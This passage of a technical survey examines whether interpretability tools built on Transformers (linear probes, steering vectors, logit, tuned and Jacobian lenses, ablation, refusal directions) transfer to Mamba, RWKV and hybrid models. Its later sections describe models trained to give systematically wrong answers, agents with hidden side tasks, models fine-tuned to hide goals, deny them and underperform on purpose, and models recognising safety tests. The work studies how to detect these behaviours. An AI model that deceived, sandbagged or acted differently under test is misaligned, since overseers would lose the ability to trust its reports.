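# Do evaluation methods built on Transformer internals work on state-space and hybrid models?

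## What the methods read and how state-space models differ

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most are Transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017 in which each token can draw directly on every earlier one through an operation called attention. State-space models, or SSMs, instead keep information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, so long inputs take less computation to process. Mamba, released in 2023, is the best-known SSM for language. Hybrid models combine both mechanisms in one network, and many recent open models are hybrids.

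Researchers who evaluate language models for safety can test a model's outputs or measure the numbers inside it while it runs. Internal measurements can, for example, flag a harmful request before the model has answered it, or locate the part of the network that a behaviour depends on. Nearly all the tools for making these measurements were developed on Transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, lists transfer to other architectures as an open problem. Several techniques have already been applied to Mamba and RWKV, which are both recurrent architectures, with "varying success", according to the survey. Whether a tool can transfer at all depends on which numbers it needs and whether the other architecture computes them.

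### A Transformer layer

Inside a Transformer each token is a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table (the embedding) and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. In the form that Barez and colleagues use, a layer makes two additions:

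h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before each component uses it. A researcher who copies a token's stream halfway through the network therefore has the sum of all the processing of that token so far in a single vector.

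Attention runs in several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token. To update token t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key of each token up to and including t, then divides by the square root of the head's width. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the tokens' values using these weights, and another learned matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. The weights are easy to print as a token-by-token table, and many detection and explanation methods start from that table.

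At each generation step, a Transformer uses the keys and values of the whole context, so it stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows by one entry per token in every layer. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) trace both the strength and the cost of attention to the fact that it keeps the whole context uncompressed.

### What Mamba computes instead

Mamba does compress. Its update runs separately on each channel, meaning each of the numbers in the layer's internal vector. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, the paper behind the newest member of the family, write out the recurrence that Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 actually run:

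hₜ = exp(Δₜ A) hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

The layer then computes its output from the state:

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + D xₜ

Their version of the output equation omits D xₜ, a simple shortcut that the released Mamba code includes. The symbols mean the following.

- xₜ is the channel's input at token t, a single number.
- hₜ is the recurrent state after token t, a short list of N numbers. It is all that the recurrence keeps of the past.
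- A is a learned negative quantity that stays the same for every token. Because it is negative, exp(Δₜ A) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a retention factor, the fraction of the old state that survives.
- Δₜ is the step size, a positive number that the layer computes from the current token.
- Bₜ sets how the input spreads over the N entries of the state, and Cₜ sets how those entries combine into the output. Both depend on the current token.
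- D is a learned constant that passes the current input straight to the output.

As an example of the recurrence, suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, and each of three tokens multiplies the state by a retention factor and then adds 1. The factor is 0.9 for the second token and 0.1 for the third. The state is 1 after the first token, 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 after the second, and 0.1 × 1.9 + 1 = 1.19 after the third.

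The first token contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of that final 1.19, the second contributes 0.1 and the third contributes 1. The third token shrank both earlier contributions by the same factor, and with a one-number state it could not drop the second and keep the first. Nothing later in the sequence can recover the three separate writes from 1.19. A softmax head at a later token could still put nearly all its weight on the first token, because that token's key and value would remain unchanged in the cache. Attention weights would also sum to 1, while these contributions sum to 1.19. Computing such contributions for every pair of tokens gives the hidden attention matrix, a stand-in for attention weights in models that have none.

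For simplicity, the example varies the retention factor while every token writes the same amount, but in Mamba a single step size, Δ, controls both. With A = −1, a retention factor of 0.9 corresponds to a step size of about 0.105 and a factor of 0.1 to a step size of about 2.30. For equal B and x, the third token would therefore write about 22 times as strongly as the second. The larger the step size, the more of the past state the model discards and the more strongly it writes the current token. This is why researchers looking for an attention-like quantity in Mamba often use Δ.

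A state rebuilt from the formula in Gu and Dao's 2023 paper can differ from the one the released code computes. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the code used Δₜ Bₜ xₜ for the write term, which is simpler than the printed formula. The two nearly coincide for small steps, but at A = −1 and a retention factor of 0.1, the write term is 0.9 times B x in the printed formula and 2.30 times B x in the code. The gap is widest at the tokens with the largest step sizes, which are often the ones an analyst cares about.

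Mamba-1 sets Δ separately for each channel. Mamba-2, introduced in Dao and Gu (2024), *Transformers are SSMs*, groups the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and gives each head one Δ and one A. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) examined a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 with 5,120 channels per layer, each with its own step size, and a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 with 80 heads per layer. A method that selects units by step size therefore has 64 times fewer units to choose from in the Mamba-2 model, and each unit covers many channels instead of one.

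A Mamba-2 head with 64 channels and N = 128 has a fixed-size state of 8,192 numbers, whether it has processed ten tokens or a hundred thousand. An attention head of width 64 stores 128 numbers per token (a key and a value), so its cache passes 8,192 numbers at the 65th token and keeps growing. The Mamba-2 head's state and each token's write to it are matrices, which makes tools that expect vectors harder to apply.

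The recurrence is one step in a larger block. The block projects the residual stream to a wider vector, passes part of it through a short convolution that mixes each token with the few just before it, runs the recurrence, multiplies the result by a gate, and projects back down. Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step before that last projection. Gu and Dao left out separate MLPs and stacked two Mamba blocks where a Transformer has one attention module and one MLP. In these models, information moves between tokens through both the convolution and the state, so a method that follows only the state will miss whatever the convolution carries. In Mamba-3, however, Lahoti and colleagues changed the recurrence so that it also takes in the previous token's input, and found that with this change and a small addition to B and C, the model no longer needed the short convolution.

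One thing survives all of these changes. Every Mamba block still adds its output to a residual stream.

### Hybrid models

A fixed-size state loses detail, and recurrent models have often done poorly on tasks that require copying or looking up earlier text. Hybrids keep a few softmax attention layers for these tasks and make the remaining layers recurrent. The recurrent layers may be Mamba-2 or a form of linear attention, which also stores the past in a fixed-size state. Gated DeltaNet, the most common linear-attention layer in current open models, erases part of what the state holds under a key before writing a new value under that key.

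Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models place three Gated DeltaNet layers before each softmax attention layer. The 35-billion-parameter version repeats this pattern ten times, for 40 layers in all, according to Qwen's model card. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies the 9-billion and 27-billion versions, which keep the same ratio, and IBM's Granite-4.0-H, which has only four softmax layers among 40. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B also has proportionally fewer softmax layers than Qwen3.5, with 4 alongside 24 Mamba-2 layers.

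| Model | Recurrent layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 Gated DeltaNet | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 30 Gated DeltaNet | 10 |
| Granite-4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 24 Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 36 blocks, each with a Mamba-2 path and an attention path | the same 36 blocks |

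Unlike the other models, Falcon-H1 runs Mamba-2 and attention in parallel on the same input in each block and sums the results, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026). Every block therefore has attention weights to inspect, but they account for only one of the two paths by which tokens influence each other.

Newer releases continue the trend. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi Linear and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, among current hybrids. On November 30, 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a suite of five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, 80% of the models' layers are Gated DeltaNet and 20% are full attention, with no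 positional encodings, which most Transformers use to represent each token's place in the text. Ai2 built Olmicro as a successor to Pythia, a set of small Transformers from 2023 that many interpretability researchers have used in their experiments. If Olmicro takes over that role, hybrids will become the usual models for interpretability research.

### Sorting methods by what they read

Barez and colleagues sort interpretability methods by the kind of evidence they give, from behavioural tests to causal accounts of internal computation. Sorting them by the quantity they take as input is more useful for judging whether they transfer.

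| What the method reads | Examples | Transformer | Pure SSM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Benchmarks, red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residual stream | Linear probes, steering vectors, lenses, many sparse autoencoders | Every layer | Every layer | Every layer |
| Attention weights or softmax heads | Attention maps, attention-sink measures, some injection detectors | Every layer | Nowhere | Softmax layers only |
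| Recurrent state or step size | State patching, state-sink measures | Nowhere | Every layer | Recurrent layers only |

Methods that use only a model's outputs don't need access to its internals. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, therefore works the same way on a Mamba model as on a Transformer.

Methods that read the residual stream are the next most portable. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to shift behaviour one way, and a lens converts the stream at a middle layer into a guess at the next token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned parts. All three need a vector per token per layer, and Su and colleagues write a hybrid's residual update in the same form as a Transformer's, with a "mixer" that is softmax attention in some layers and linear attention in the others. A method can also read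 a layer's output at the write site, just before it is added to the stream, and that point also exists in every architecture discussed here.

A pure Mamba model has no softmax attention and therefore no table of attention weights, so a detector that takes such a table as input cannot run until someone constructs a substitute. In Qwen3.5-9B, such a detector can run on 8 of the 32 layers. The *qwen3_5 module* in TransformerLens, a library that researchers use to read and edit activations, therefore treats attention as optional and lets each layer have either kind of mixer.

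State-space layers have a recurrent state, hₜ, which attention layers lack, but it is hard to access. To save time, the fast Mamba code computes the state in the processor's small on-chip memory and writes only the layer's final output back to main memory. A researcher who wants to read the state usually has to run a slower version of the layer that saves it.

Four terms recur in nearly every experiment on these models.

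A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples so that the sum is high when a property such as harmfulness is present. Probing leaves the model unchanged, and it shows that information about the property can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector can keep a high AUROC on a new model even when its old threshold is no longer suitable.

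Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from a different input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Ablation removes or zeroes a component to see what depends on it.

Patching can show that a group of layers matters when ablation alone would suggest it doesn't. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary of word pairs and asked it for the partner of one word. Zeroing the output of one group of Gated DeltaNet layers left accuracy at 1.00. But when they copied that group's output at the final position from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, the model gave the first prompt's answer in 99% of cases. Later layers used the group's output when it was present but could compensate when it was removed.

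### Running is not the same as working

The sorting predicts where a method can run, but not whether its results mean the same thing on the new model as on the old one. Barez and colleagues warn that tools that work on a model's internals can fail without raising an error, and give the example of a steering vector that has stopped working. A probe can fail in the same way, because it returns a number for any vector of the right length.

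The residual stream is a good test of this because it looks so similar across architectures. Transformers develop massive activations, which are a few entries in the stream that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. They usually appear at the first token and stay fairly steady through most of the middle layers. Su and colleagues found that in hybrids, the same entries spike just before each softmax layer. In ten test models with sparse attention, the peak within a run of linear layers fell immediately before the softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases. The pattern recurred in 12 public checkpoints, including Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H, though the spikes tended to merge into plateaus when softmax layers were close together. These spikes might not affect a probe that reads only the last token. But if a probe averages over all tokens, its input could change sharply from one layer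 to the next for reasons unrelated to harmfulness. Its designer therefore cannot assume that the layer that works best in a Transformer has a counterpart at the same relative depth in a hybrid.

Shared vocabulary also causes problems. Mamba-2 has "heads", and a tool that ranks a Transformer's heads can rank these too. Jiang and Zhang used step sizes to pick out the Mamba-2 heads that respond most to the start of a text. Ablating those heads hurt the model, but ablating a nearly separate set hurt it at least as much, so the probe had found heads that matter but not the only ones.

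Ablation, which seems the most straightforward of the four methods, removes different things depending on the architecture. Borobia and colleagues removed one type of component at a time from Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. In Qwen3.5 they skipped whole layers, which removes the MLP along with the token mixing. In Falcon-H1 they could zero one of the two parallel paths and leave everything else in place. They caution that effect sizes therefore can't be compared between the two models.

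Removing all 18 linear-attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B lowered its average score on five benchmarks to 0.202, and in their control, removing 18 layers at random lowered it to 0.199. At that level of damage, the score can't be used to separate the effect of losing linear attention from the effect of losing three-quarters of the network. Without the control, the first result could easily be misread as evidence that linear attention is vital to this model.

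Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, seemed to separate the cases better, but most of the difference came from one trial. Perplexity rose from 7.6 to 625 without the six softmax layers, and to an average of 41,154 across five trials that each removed six random layers. The paper infers, with a warning about the variance, that targeted removal may do less damage than random removal. However, one random trial removed the network's first layer, a Gated DeltaNet layer, and produced a perplexity above 200,000. The other four averaged about 350, which is lower than the perplexity without the softmax layers. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much this model depends on its first layer.

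## Steering vectors, lenses and truth probes on Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was the first direct test of the question. It repeated three published Transformer experiments on two recurrent neural network (RNN) architectures, Mamba and RWKV. RWKV alternates a form of linear attention with a block much like an MLP. A conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, appeared in 2025. All three methods work on the residual stream, so the researchers expected them to run without changes. They also expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than Transformers, because all information about earlier tokens has to reach later ones through one compressed state.

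### Steering the stream and the state

A steering vector starts from pairs of examples. Paulo and colleagues used an existing set of two-way multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, short-sighted pursuit of reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. One corrigibility question says that the developers would like the model to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Each question appears twice, once with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and once with the other letter. The steering vector for layer ℓ is the difference between two averages:

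v_ℓ = E[h_ℓ | z] − E[h_ℓ | ¬z]

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at the answer letter, z marks the answers that match the behaviour and ¬z marks the others. To steer the model, the researchers multiply v_ℓ by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and add the result to the stream as the model runs.

For a fair comparison, the researchers chose a recurrent model, Mamba 2.8B, and a Transformer of nearly the same size, BTLM-3B. Both were trained on the SlimPajama text corpus, and the researchers then fine-tuned both for chat.

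Steering worked on both models, most strongly in the middle layers, but the effects were moderate. The largest change in answer probability was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. These maxima come from different behaviours, so their ratio doesn't measure how steerable Mamba is relative to a Transformer. They are also best cases, because the researchers reported the most responsive layer for each multiplier. Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on a good share of the seven behaviours. Steering barely changed sycophancy or refusal at this size, and its effect on sycophancy was very weak in both models, so at least that failure isn't specific to Mamba.

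The larger pair, RWKV-v5 7B and Llama 2 7B, gave similar results with one difference. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 but more steadily, as Llama 2's response did not always increase with the multiplier. This pair is less well matched because Llama 2's chat version had its own training. Neither pair supports the prediction that recurrent models would be easier to steer.

The multiple-choice format limits all of these results. It measures how likely the model is to pick one of two letters, and the steering vector comes from the same kind of question. A 0.15 increase in the probability of picking the answer that expresses a wish to survive may not mean the model behaves differently in a conversation. The problem is worse for refusal, because choosing between two written replies is a different task from responding to a harmful request.

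Recurrent models also offer a second place to intervene. Paulo and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the state s_ℓ, which in Mamba includes both the recurrent state and the recent inputs held for the short convolution:

u_ℓ = E[s_ℓ | z] − E[s_ℓ | ¬z]

Adding u_ℓ to the state also changed the models' answers. Using both vectors together usually had a slightly larger effect than using one, but less than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination slightly weakened the response. The researchers suggest that the two interventions overlap. A vector added to the stream becomes part of the input from which later layers compute their states, so steering the stream also changes those states. Saturation could produce the same pattern if a model that has already shifted most of the way responds less to a second vector.

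State steering has the practical advantage that a single change to the state carries forward to later tokens, while stream steering adds its vector at every generated token. The researchers asked RWKV-v5 7B for a story about dogs and changed its state once, at the last token before the response. A vector for "use French" minus "write in English" produced a story in French. A vector for text-message style minus novel style produced a chatty message at multiplier 1 and only "U ok?" at multiplier 2.

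These are a few examples without scores, so they don't show how reliable the method is or how long one edit lasts. In Mamba, each later token multiplies the edit by that token's retention factor. If the factor stayed at 0.9, about 12% of the edit would remain after 20 tokens, although by then the French already in the context would help keep the model in French.

### Multiplying activations instead of adding a direction

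In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for places where a model's activations limit its performance, then steer the model by amplifying those activations. They mainly study a 130-million-parameter Mamba with 24 layers, numbered from 0.

To choose a layer, they split the model's weights into sparsely used components and measured how evenly each layer uses them. They chose layer 20, where this measure, an entropy, spikes. Within that layer they built a hidden attention matrix and used it to combine the hidden states of all tokens into one vector. They kept the 668 of its 768 units that varied most across texts and called them delta-sensitive, attributing the variation to the step size Δ. Next they zeroed these units one at a time. For 435 units, this lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%, and they multiplied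 those units by 5. For another 155, it made little difference, and they multiplied those by 2.

Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% over six benchmarks covering question answering, reasoning, instruction following and long inputs. They tuned the multipliers on general text, not on the benchmarks. The conference abstract gives this average for five SSMs, but the full text gives it for seven.

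Several of the paper's results are reasons to treat the number with caution. For Mamba alone, the paper reports an average gain of 23.32% but a largest gain of 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average can't exceed the largest value it includes. In a separate control experiment, steering layer 20 left IFEval accuracy at 72.5%, the same as without steering. The paper also reports that the unmodified 130-million-parameter model scored 100% on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, with inputs cut to 256 tokens.

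The control supports the narrower claim that the choice of layer matters, because applying the same steering at layers 18, 19, 21 or 22 lowered IFEval accuracy to between 59% and 69%. But the steering amplified 590 of the 768 units (77%), so "bottleneck" overstates how narrow the set is.

### Reading predictions from the middle of the network

The second experiment by Paulo and colleagues was on lenses. To see why these don't depend on attention, write the model's final scores as they do, where F_k is whatever layer k computes and L is the last layer:

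f(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + … + F_L(h_L)] W_U

W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens simply drops all the layers that have yet to run:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

The tuned lens first applies a learned correction, with a separate matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

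Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the prediction at layer ℓ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. F_k can be attention, an MLP or a Mamba block, provided the layers are pre-norm residual blocks, where each block normalises its own input and adds its output to an otherwise unchanged stream. The original 2017 Transformer normalised after the addition, so its stream is not a plain running sum, and it is unclear whether the same reading applies to it. Nearly all recent Transformers are pre-norm, as are Mamba and RWKV.

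Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B. They also compared Mamba 1.4B with an RWKV model and a Pythia Transformer of similar size, all trained on the Pile. In the recurrent models, as in Transformers, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

Mamba's early layers were the exception. The logit lens did much worse there than on RWKV, and mostly returned the input token, because these Mamba models use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. In the first layers, the residual stream is still close to the current token's embedding. The lens scores each candidate token by its dot product with the stream, so the input token usually scores highest. A tuned lens trained on a small Mamba also returned input tokens in the early layers, and at every size tested, Mamba's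 tuned lens was worse than the other models' at the same relative depth. The researchers suspect the shared matrix caused this too. Sharing the matrix is a separate design choice from using a recurrent state, so the poor early readings are weak evidence about state-space models in general.

### The Jacobian lens

The newest lens comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by the AI company Anthropic. Instead of training a correction, they derive one from the model. They measure how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer at the same token and every later one. They then average these derivatives over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

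J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The lens returns a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list sometimes included "fake" or "fictional" during safety tests, a sign that the model had recognised the test. The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise.

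Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a unit direction v in the stream,

‖J v‖ = ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v)

where a is the average size of the model's response to v, ρ_τ measures how steady the response stays from one later token to the next, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. The lens therefore favours effects that are large, steady and consistent. It can miss a direction whose effect is strong but brief.

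The lens is defined using only derivatives, so it extends to Mamba, but it would pick up quickly forgotten information more weakly. If an effect on later tokens travels only through one state with a constant retention factor, its average strength over the next 100 tokens is about 9% of its initial strength at a factor of 0.9, and about 0.1% at a factor of 0.1. A real model has many layers and can write the same information to its state again, so this example illustrates only the direction of the bias.

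Wang and Reid (2026) test the lens on another kind of recurrence in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. A looped Transformer passes each token through the same layers several times, so it is recurrent over depth, whereas Mamba is recurrent over tokens. One model they tested, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. A lens fitted to Ouro's final output returned only punctuation for the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful content appeared from the second loop onwards.

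Wang and Reid traced the concept "Italy" through Ouro using a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. The word "Italy" never appears in the prompt. The lens could follow the concept within a loop but not from one loop to the next. Ouro's training requires the state at the end of every loop to be decodable into a next token. According to Wang and Reid, each loop therefore converts its conclusions into a token-like form, and the next loop rebuilds the concept in a way that no averaged linear map can follow. Huginn-0125 runs a four-layer core 16 times and doesn't have that training requirement. In that model, a lens worked only within about two passes of its target. Wang and Reid also warn that a standard activation recorder keeps only the last pass through a reused layer and gives no error.

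Their baseline, Qwen3.6-27B, is more relevant to hybrids than the looped models are. They describe it as a standard Transformer, but Qwen's model card lists linear attention in 48 of its 64 layers, the same three-to-one pattern as in Qwen3.5. On this model the Jacobian lens gave readable concepts from about layer 24 to layer 48 and recovered "Italy" across a distance of 39 layers. This is good evidence that the lens works on a hybrid, even though the experiment had a different aim.

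### Truth probes on the Alice and Bob models

Paulo and colleagues' third experiment, the one closest to safety evaluation, tested whether a probe can recover the right answer from inside a model that has learned to give a wrong one. They fine-tuned separate versions of Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B on each of eleven true-or-false tasks, including capital cities, sentiment and arithmetic. They trained each version to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it contained "Bob".

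They fitted the probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. This design imitates a real difficulty, since people can check a model's honesty on easy questions but most need the detector on questions they can't check.

The paper lists seven linear methods. Five use correct labels: logistic regression, mass-mean probing, linear discriminant analysis, and versions of logistic regression and difference in means that use contrast pairs. A contrast pair is the same question with two opposite answers. The other two methods need no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the two answers in a pair opposite truth values. Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) separates the pairs by how their activations differ. The table gives average AUROC over the eleven tasks for the six methods with reported averages.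 "Mixed prompts" means the training data included both Alice and Bob.

| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CCS, Alice prompts | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CCS, mixed prompts | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CRC, Alice prompts | 0.71 | 0.68 |
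| CRC, mixed prompts | 0.69 | 0.66 |

BTLM averages 0.71 on contrast-pair logistic regression, according to the task-by-task scores in the paper's appendix. The main results instead give 0.52, which is the score for the last task alone and would put Mamba far ahead. With that corrected, Mamba leads by at most 0.07. The paper tested only one model of each kind, too few to attribute such a gap to architecture, but the probes clearly transferred.

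The averages hide large differences between tasks. Mamba's logistic-regression probe scored 0.97 on sentiment but only 0.46 on modular addition and 0.50 on squaring. For modular addition, the model's activations may have contained little information about the correct answers, since its own answers on hard Alice questions scored only 0.59. That explanation works less well for squaring, where its answers scored 0.77.

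The unsupervised probes did worse when the training data mixed Alice with Bob, and CCS fell almost to chance in both models. The Transformer again had the same problem. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a method that needs no labels is most useful when nobody knows which answers are honest.

Mamba did worse on a related test. The researchers collected the probe outputs from all layers into one vector x and fitted a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, to the easy Alice questions. They then scored each new question by its distance from that distribution:

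d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A large distance should indicate that the model is in its Bob mode. Average AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82 for Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 for BTLM, depending on the probe. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the logistic-regression version had an AUROC of 0.60 on Mamba and 1.00 on BTLM. A team using this method on Mamba would therefore have to check it on each task.

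### Deception probes on current hybrids

A 2.8-billion-parameter model is very small by current standards, and size strongly affects how well probes work. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested deception probes on Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was at chance for the 1.5-billion models, 70–80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for the versions trained to reason. If a deception probe fails on a small Mamba, the model's size is at least as likely a cause as its recurrent state. A success is more informative, because it shows that the method can work on the architecture.

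Results now exist for much larger hybrids. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the assistant says something it has reason to believe is false. It tested nine models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron 3 and Kimi K3 families, all of which are hybrid. Nemotron 3 models mix Mamba and Transformer layers (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025), and the largest has 550 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

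In the main test, a model worked as an agent with tools, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers added a question, such as whether the model had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the reply, and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions.

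These probes read the residual stream at six depths. On most of the larger models, averaged linear probes scored within 0.05 of more complex designs that combine many tokens and layers. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probes reached 0.89 and the complex designs 0.98. Hybrid layers in general are unlikely to explain this gap, since the other large hybrids don't show it. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not include a matched Transformer, so their results show that deception probes can work very well on hybrids, but not whether the recurrent layers reduce the probes' accuracy.

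Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Rewording the added question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

In a further test, similar to the Alice and Bob experiment, the researchers questioned eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. Access to the model's internals added little on this test, because the much simpler method of comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the main probe.

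There is less evidence on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built mean-difference probes from 16 pairs of prompts and found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of all six models they tried. The model listed as "Nemotron3-49B" is Llama3.3-Nemotron-49B, a descendant of the Llama Transformers rather than one of NVIDIA's hybrids, and none of the other five is a Mamba or linear-attention hybrid either. Their conclusion that the signal is present "irrespective of their size or architecture" has therefore not been tested on a recurrent model.

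## A harm detector carried from Llama to Mamba, RWKV and a hybrid

Paulo and colleagues fitted new probes and steering vectors for every model they studied. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tried the harder task of training a harm detector on one model and using it on another with a different architecture. The source model was a Transformer, usually Llama-3.1-8B. The main target was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure Mamba-1 model, and the others included RWKV-6 7B and Zamba2-7B. Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with 81 layers, mostly Mamba-2. It applies attention at only 13 of them, reusing two sets of attention weights.

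### The refusal direction

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests, so their activations must differ between requests they decline and requests they answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in a Transformer's residual stream controls much of this behaviour. Like the steering vectors of Paulo and colleagues, it is a difference of two means, here over harmful and harmless instructions, and adding it to the stream made models refuse harmless ones. Bosco and Srinivasan do the same subtraction at each layer ℓ and scale the result to length one:

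u_ℓ = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

The detector, which is separate from this direction, is a linear probe fitted by logistic regression to activations averaged over the prompt's tokens. It returns a probability that the prompt is harmful.

The name "refusal direction" is slightly too specific for u_ℓ. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering along the first could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the second tended to produce a refusal without changing that judgement. Falcon-Mamba complies with only about one in ten plainly harmful prompts, so the harmful prompts and the refused prompts are almost the same set, and the subtraction will mix harmfulness with refusal. Refusal directions are also less reliable than the 2024 result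 suggests. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), adding the refusal direction made Qwen and Llama models refuse benign prompts but had no effect on Mistral or Gemma models.

### Aligning two models with a rotation

Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, but the hundredth number in one has nothing to do with the hundredth number in the other. A probe copied straight across would be meaningless. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore ran the same prompts through both models, collected the paired activations X_s (source) and X_t (target), and looked for the matrix R that best turns one set into the other:

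R = argmin ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

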